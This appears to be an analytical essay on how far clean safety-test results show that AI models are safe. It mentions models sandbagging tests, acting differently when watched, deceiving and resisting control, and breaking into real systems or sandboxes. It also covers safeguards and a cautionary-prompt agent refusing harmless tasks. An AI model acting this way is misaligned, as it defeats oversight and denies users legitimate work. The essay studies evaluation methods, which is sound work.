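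| Detector | Harmless replies flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16% | 7% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7% | 51% | 74% |
| Refusal-phrase rules | 23% | 16% | 80% |
| BERT classifier | 4% | 74% | 66% |
| Trojan Detection Challenge classifier | 11% | 30% | 81% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 47% | 76% |

They chose Llama Guard because they thought it more important "to remain conservative" and avoid counting harmless behaviour as a jailbreak. They describe its false alarm rate as the lowest, although the BERT classifier's was lower.

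This is a sensible choice for a paper about an attack. PAIR makes up to 90 attempts per request and stops at the first one the detector accepts, so a single false alarm would turn a failed attack into a reported success and make PAIR look more effective than it was.

The same choice would be reckless in a test meant to certify that a model is safe. PAIR recorded no successful jailbreaks of Claude 2 on 100 requests, but that is weak evidence of safety because the detector had missed nearly half of the jailbreaks in the comparison. PAIR keeps trying after a miss, so the detector gets another chance if the target keeps giving harmful replies. If a request drew only one or two harmful replies, though, the detector could easily have missed them all, and PAIR would have recorded a failed attack.

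In a simple test with one reply per prompt, Llama Guard's 53% recall would raise the sceptical regulator's requirement from 299 clean trials to about 560, while GPT-4's 93% recall would raise it only to about 320. GPT-4 would produce more than twice as many false alarms for people to check, but a certifier has good reason to pay for that work.

Kaur uses "conservative" in the opposite sense from Chao and colleagues. If testers don't know how often their procedure flags acceptable models, Kaur's conservative choice is to assume a high rate, which makes a clean result weaker evidence that a model is acceptable. A report that calls its detector conservative should therefore state which error the detector avoids.

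### Making developers show that a model is safe

In many dangerous industries, the manufacturer has to supply the evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same rule for high-risk AI. Regulators would set a limit for each kind of risk, and developers would have to show that their activities stay below it. Its example limits are a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock. The examples give no time period, and a limit per year would be very different from a limit per model.

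There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the model best, controls access to it and profits from its release. If nobody has good evidence either way, it seems fairer to make the developer wait than to expose people to a risk they had no say in.

Wasil and colleagues also quote Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Earlier flights had landed safely, which looked like a clean result, even though their booster seals had eroded. Feynman argued that these landings did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion.

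*Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risks, goes further and would prohibit development above a certain level of computing power without affirmative evidence of safety. It objects that policies "reverse the burden of proof" when they allow developers to continue until a test finds a dangerous capability. Under such policies, a test that finds nothing counts as permission to continue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly marks down one developer for offering no advance proof that its safeguards are sufficient.

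AI developers don't yet have the kind of evidence that nuclear engineers have. Wasil and colleagues cite the American rule that a reactor design must be expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers estimate that rate from how often pumps and valves fail and how those failures combine. There is no comparable account of how a language model fails, and *Taking control* concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Where that is true, requiring developers to show it amounts to a ban until somebody finds out how. Some supporters of the requirement would accept a ban, but they should defend it as one.

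Wasil and colleagues don't expect tests of outputs to be enough, so they also want evidence about a model's internal workings and its training. In one test they suggest, which resembles a positive control, a developer would receive a mixture of honest and deceptive models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, and would have to tell them apart by examining their internals. In 2024, they knew of no findings from reverse-engineering models' internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Developers now use reverse-engineering tools in their audits, as Anthropic did to look for evaluation awareness, but this is still far from showing that a risk is below 1 in 100,000.

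### Agents that may be too dangerous to test

Testing may not help with some future systems. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) discuss long-term planning agents, which choose actions for their effects over long periods. They argue that a sufficiently capable one would have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, and that tests would be unlikely to reveal this. They propose prohibiting developers from building such agents.

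The argument rests on a dilemma described in *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating agents by their sequences of actions. If testers give the agent access to the real world, a failure could do irreversible harm, but if they use an artificial environment, the agent may recognise that it is artificial and behave well, much as people do in job interviews.

An unsafe agent that always recognises the test is as likely to get a clean result as a safe one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Under the decision rule with L = 100, no number of clean results could justify a release unless the odds that the agent is unsafe were already 1 in 100 or lower before the first test.

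The Mythos 5 incident and UK AISI's doubts about why newer models behaved better give some support to both halves of the dilemma. But the dilemma doesn't yet hold in general, because UK AISI's simulated scenarios exposed Mythos 5 in most runs without endangering anyone.

Cohen and colleagues write about more capable agents, and a tester can't tell from clean results alone when a model has become one. A ban would also need a way to identify the agents it covers. If regulators relied on capability tests, an agent could underperform on purpose. The paper also proposes strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents. Such controls avoid some of the problem because they don't depend on how an agent behaves in a test.

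### One failure against any number of passes

Logic gives a more general reason to doubt clean results. Computer scientists define a safety property as a statement that some bad thing never happens, such as "no program ever escapes the sandbox". One escape refutes the statement, but no finite list of passed tests can prove it, because an untested input might still allow an escape. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents. A Π₁ statement makes a claim about every case, while a Σ₁ statement claims that at least one case exists. The paper cites a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. In July, agents combined several of its vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

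The logic is correct, but it applies only to claims that something never happens. "This model does harm in fewer than 1% of conversations like these" is a claim about a rate, and 299 clean trials are decent evidence for it. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs enough evidence to act on, not proof, just as no engineer could prove that a bridge will never fall. A flagged failure isn't automatically conclusive either, since most of the flags that Schwinn and colleagues checked were false alarms. The argument is strongest for harms so severe that one occurrence would be intolerable, because people then want something close to "never".

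Some safety claims also rest on more than a list of passed tests. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* acknowledges that someone can check every path in a system if the number of paths is finite and they can all be listed. The remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the system in use.

*The Same Zero* (2026) shows how much this kind of design can matter. It compared defences for AI agents on 380 attack cases each, and two of them had an attack success rate of zero. One blocked high-risk tools unless the platform had recorded an authorisation, which the model couldn't forge, and restricted what authorised actions could touch. The other relied on a cautionary prompt. With that prompt, the model still proposed the malicious tool in 23% of cases, but mostly left out the details needed to run it, so the attacks didn't count as successful.

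The gate blocks certain tools, which supports its zero result and should also stop untried attacks that need one of those tools. The prompt's zero result depends on the model continuing to fill in its forms badly.

Whoever has to prove safety should therefore prove it for the complete product. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) argues against using scores for a model's outputs on fixed inputs as evidence about its alignment in real use. In the agent experiment, a tester who studied only the model would have missed the gate, which was the best reason to trust the result.

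### The case against demanding proof

A regulator who demands proof that a system poses no danger can always ask for more tests. After 299 clean trials, the regulator can ask for trials in another language, then with another attack method, then enough trials to rule out a lower harm rate. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) assigns developers the burden of establishing safety throughout a system's life, but concedes that "100% proof is unlikely to be obtained in some domains".

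Regulators can answer much of the objection by committing to criteria in advance. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the rates the test should be able to detect and the decision criteria before anyone decides on a release. A developer who then meets the criteria doesn't have to do more. This works for a harm rate of 1%, but for very rare and catastrophic harms, no practical number of prompts would satisfy a reasonable criterion. For those harms, Kaur advises admitting that clean results can't settle the matter and naming the other evidence the developer relies on. Until people agree on what that evidence should be, the complaint about open-ended demands remains fair.

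Delay also does harm. If a model would help doctors catch more cancers, patients lose out every month it goes unreleased. The loss ratio accounts for this, because greater harm from delay lowers L and therefore the standard of evidence. A regulator who publishes only a required number of prompts hides that trade-off and can't explain why the same number should apply to a medical model and a novelty chatbot. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports affirmative safety and suggests that this approach could encourage phased releases. A limited release would bring some benefits sooner and do less harm if the model turned out to be unsafe.

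The objection with the best experimental support is that requiring proof only about harm favors models that refuse more requests. In the experiment with disguised requests, the model that best distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones also refused the fewest harmful ones, so a test of harm alone would have ranked it last. Zhang and colleagues credit Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt with seeing the effect in 2023, using a single harmless prompt as a control, and say that no later paper continued to use such a control.

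The two agents in *The Same Zero* also differed on harmless tasks. The one with the gate completed all 20, and the one with the cautionary prompt completed none. A regulator who looked only at attack success would have rated them the same.

Regulators can deal with this by making developers prove both that the model does little harm and that it refuses few legitimate requests. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) did something similar for AI assistants in biology, setting a 20% limit on how often safeguards could block harmless requests matched to the hazardous ones. The safeguards blocked hazardous requests more often than harmless ones, but the upper confidence limits for blocking harmless requests were 51.8% and 40.9%, so the safeguards failed the second requirement. As with the sceptical regulator's 299 trials, the test hadn't shown that the true rates were below 20%, which doesn't prove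 that they were above it.

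## How developers and regulators treat a clean result

In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model without knowing whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Their tests had neither shown that ability nor ruled it out, so both companies added the protections they had planned for a model that had it.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a model also needed ASL-3 if the company had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below that threshold. A test score below the threshold was therefore not enough unless the gap was clear.

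Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Sonnet 4 raised the average by a factor of 1.70 and Opus 4 by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic considered a factor of up to 2.8 acceptable, and expected a factor of 5 to create significant additional risk.

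Both models were under the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged Opus 4 too close to it and cleared only Sonnet 4. A rough calculation supports treating them differently if the margins on the published averages, 11 to 13 percentage points, are standard deviations and each group had nine people. The 95% interval would then run from about 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4 and from about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4, so only Sonnet 4's would stay below the limit. If the margins are already 95% intervals, this trial alone wouldn't be enough to clear either model.

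The other tests of Opus 4 disagreed with one another.

| Test | Anthropic's rule | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| First virology task | Below 50% rules the concern out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second virology task | Same | 72% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Concern if it matches or beats experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Concern if one complete design evades several screening methods | No complete design |

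A score between 50% and 80% on the virology tasks called for more testing, so the rule allowed all three verdicts. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Experts from Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon but still made critical errors.

Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made the same point in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

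According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then put classifiers on Opus 4's inputs and outputs to block help with biological weapons, offered rewards for reports of jailbreaks that worked reliably, and tightened security around the model's weights. It also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy the weights. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

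### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it treated the model as High anyway.

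The agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but worse than the median expert. It was no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting, although all of them beat the average human score. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, gave it ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven invited experts were impressed by its knowledge but found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

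One set of low scores probably reflected a change in the product rather than the agent's ability. While SecureBio was testing it on two other question sets, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and instead answered after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's, and anyone who saw only those scores would have thought the new model less dangerous than o3.

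OpenAI was cautious mainly because its previous models were already close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could take a model past it even if no single one looked important. A developer that compares each model only with the last can report "no significant change" every time and miss the cumulative effect.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse to help with weapons and added two layers of monitoring to all its traffic. A fast classifier picks out anything about biology, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the reply. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thought releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the company used the same precautionary reasoning for its next major model.

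Neither company held its model back. Safeguards gave them an option between an ordinary release and a delay, but also blocked some legitimate requests. If a safeguard prevents 90% of the harm that an unsafe release would do, it cuts the earlier loss ratio from 100 to 10, and the developer needs much less evidence that the model itself is safe. But the developer then needs evidence that the safeguard works, and much of that evidence is another clean result, from people who looked for jailbreaks and found none.

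### Whether "cannot rule out" still triggers protections

OpenAI has continued to choose the cautious rating when the evidence is uncertain. Its Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards for a model rated High, and for ChatGPT agent the company followed a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The safeguards depend on the company choosing the cautious rating, but it has now done so in two areas of risk.

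Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, and the company adds some caution by testing for an alert threshold that a model would reach earlier. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, if a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that neither that model nor any other it develops before the next regular test has reached the critical level.

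Suppose the critical level is a score of 80 and the alert threshold is 60. A score of 50 then clears both the tested model and its successors until the next test. This is reasonable if scores rise by less than 20 points between tests and the tests don't understate ability by much. A sudden jump in ability could exceed that margin before anyone runs the next test.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy to rely more on regular risk reports, in which it argues for an overall level of risk. It explained that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that its own uncertainty was a weak basis for asking the rest of the industry to act. For biology, it now distinguishes the ability to help make known weapons (CB-1) from the ability to help make new ones (CB-2).

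In September 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its reason was that Opus 5.5 was only modestly different from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Reporting why a model fell short, rather than only that it did, lets testers look for the same weakness in the next one.

According to the same system card, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. It still set a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's capabilities, while it worked to make the classifiers block fewer harmless requests.

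So doubt still leads to protections in practice. But readers of Anthropic's 2025 rule could see in advance what the company would do if it couldn't tell, and a judgement about overall risk is harder for an outsider to predict or dispute.

### The "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Mythos has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

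The system card presents its alignment assessment as a change from an earlier one, as the contents of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, indicate. Much of the case for the rating is therefore in the risk report that Anthropic published in August, before Mythos 5.2 came out. That report makes eight main claims, and tests of the model's behaviour support only some of them. One claim is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which Anthropic has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". It has four supports:

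| Evidence | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models actually had | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment, which includes behavioural tests | Unlikely |

None of the four pieces of evidence is enough on its own to conclude that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how they combine. If each divided the odds of hidden misalignment by 3 and all four were independent, together they would divide the odds by 81. But they might divide the odds by little more than 3 if they all depended on the same mistaken assumption.

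They aren't fully independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed serious misalignment in them, and the Mythos 5 incidents showed that Anthropic's pre-release audit could miss it. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain.

The August report also relies on defences that should work even if a model is misaligned, such as monitoring of Anthropic's internal use, code review and sandboxes. It argues that models would struggle to get around these defences because they probably lack strong covert capabilities. It rates the defences "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain situations. It rates them only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unnoticed misalignment that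 affects everything a model does, which is the case that matters most if the tests are wrong.

A "low" rating based on several kinds of evidence is more credible than one based on clean tests alone. It is also harder to check, because a reader can recalculate a confidence limit but can't do the same for a verbal judgment like "somewhat unlikely". As cheema points out, Anthropic asks Claude in its published principles to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If the company could show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, the model's clean tests would be much stronger evidence.

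### Evaluators who decline to give a verdict

In January 2026 Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo expected those experiments to take a long time and gave no formal assessment. In the model's system card, Anthropic tells readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

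Apollo's conclusion of "no evidence either way" is unusual, because an evaluator with no bad findings could have written "we found no egregious misalignment" and let readers infer that the model was aligned. Taken strictly, Apollo's phrase means that a misaligned model would have been just as likely to pass as an aligned one. That is probably slightly exaggerated, since some models misbehave even when they suspect a test, as GPT-6 Astra did in UK AISI's scenarios. But Apollo had no way to measure how strong the evidence from the clean result was, and readers would probably have given it too much weight.

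An evaluator can also decline to explain an improvement, as UK AISI did when it would not confidently attribute the fall in attacks after Mythos 5 to better training. A developer could treat such a report as neutral and release the model. But if the developer has to show that the model is safe, it needs other evidence, because the evaluator hasn't reached a verdict.

Outside scrutiny can accidentally reveal what a clean result missed. Anthropic's first search for cases of Claude breaking into real systems missed one of the four incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the overlooked transcripts while gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluator.

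The wider scan that followed had two stages. The first searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. Claude did not review the other 98%, so the finding of no further serious incidents depends heavily on how well the first stage worked.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

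They reasoned that a model could cause such harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and it did badly enough for them to conclude that it lacked the necessary abilities.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and published their findings in April 2026. Barrett and colleagues argue that failing a task gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The model may have failed on purpose, or lacked tools, memory or instructions that it would have in real use. DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might underperform deliberately but had not ruled it out. The reviewers point out that a model aware enough to scheme would also have the means and a motive to fail a test of awareness.

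The reviewers also think the number of tests overstates the evidence. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. They consider only two of the five stealth tests informative, the one where the model must cover its tracks and the one where it must get prohibited content past a monitor. In another stealth test, the model swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, which doesn't suggest inability.

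A lower bound can still be evidence. Suppose a model that lacks an ability fails a test 95% of the time, and one that has it fails 50% of the time, either because of poor tools or on purpose. A failure then nearly halves the odds that the model has the ability. Barrett and colleagues in effect accept this when they judge that the results give "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show stealth or awareness skills in DeepMind's tests, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use. They don't put numbers on this because the tests overlap and the probabilities would be too subjective.

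The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires great stealth. Their best example is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. That was an accident, so it doesn't directly contradict a claim about scheming. But it shows that one bad change can get past ordinary oversight and do enormous damage, and a scheming model might need only one such change.

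The evidence they ask for goes well beyond more tests:

- the prompts, tools, thresholds and logs from each test, and what the developer did to prevent deliberate underperformance
- tests of the complete system that staff will use, including its tools and memory
- a list of ways the system could cause harm, with a numerical target for each risk and an estimate of what remains
- evidence that monitoring and human review work under pressure
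- a date or a change in the model after which the argument no longer holds

They also criticize DeepMind for not examining the model's internal activity, which might show whether the model lacks awareness or has it but doesn't act on it.

Some of the standards that the critics apply to DeepMind's safety case cannot currently be met. They note that engineers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can show this by testing outputs alone. They accept that its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. DeepMind made the criticism possible by publishing its reasoning in detail.

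### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes commitments that address several of these concerns. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models.

Under-elicitation happens when a tester fails to bring out an ability the model has. Developers who sign the chapter commit to using state-of-the-art methods to minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers. Suitable methods include better prompts, extra training, more computing time and added tools. The effort must at least match what realistic attackers could do, and the tests must suit the way people will use the model. A developer who finds nothing after asking a few questions through an ordinary chat window would not meet this standard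 if attackers could give the model specialist software.

Signatories must also define risk levels in advance and apply a safety margin when deciding whether each risk is acceptable. The margin must account for abilities that improve after the test, under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that attackers may get around. The developer must deal with any unacceptable risk before going ahead.

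Suppose a developer considers a score of 60% on a hacking test unacceptable. Users have raised such scores by up to 15 percentage points after release. With a margin of at least 15 points, the developer would treat any score above 45% as a failure. A model that scores 50% would then fail, although it would have passed without the margin.

The Code doesn't specify how large a margin should be. The developer chooses it and has to justify it in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This gives regulators a specific claim to challenge, but a developer can still choose a narrow margin and defend it well. Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 had a similar margin between a factor of 2.8, which the company considered acceptable, and a factor of 5, at which it expected significant additional risk.

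### Reporting a clean result

Outsiders can't judge any of these decisions without the underlying counts, which developers have seldom published. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine disclosures gave enough information to correct for related prompts. The review ends before the two precautionary decisions could have influenced anyone, so developers may have improved since.

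Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for each category of harm. Most readers need far fewer. The most important fields are what counts as one trial, the exact counts, the upper confidence limit, how often the procedure flags known-unsafe and acceptable models, and the strongest claim the result supports.

The template has no separate field for missing results or for the detector's recall. A positive control partly makes up for the second omission, because a poor detector will also miss unsafe behaviour in the control. But a reader who wants to know how common harmful replies could be still needs the recall figure. With both additions, a report on the thousand harmful requests might look like this:

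| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| One trial | One request with one reply, all requests written separately |
| Attempts | 1,000 |
| Missing results | 100, all from a server failure |
| Harmful replies found | 0 of 900 |
| Detector's recall | 80%, measured on replies from a similar model |
| Upper limit on the harm rate | 0.42%, with 95% confidence |
| Known-unsafe models flagged | 18 of 20 |
| Acceptable models flagged | 1 of 20 |
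| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 240 requests of this kind draw a harmful reply |

The upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is 3 ÷ (900 × 0.8), or about 0.42%. This assumes that the missing attempts resembled the others and that the detector's recall is the same for the new model. A developer who wrote only "no harmful replies in 1,000 requests" would hide both assumptions.
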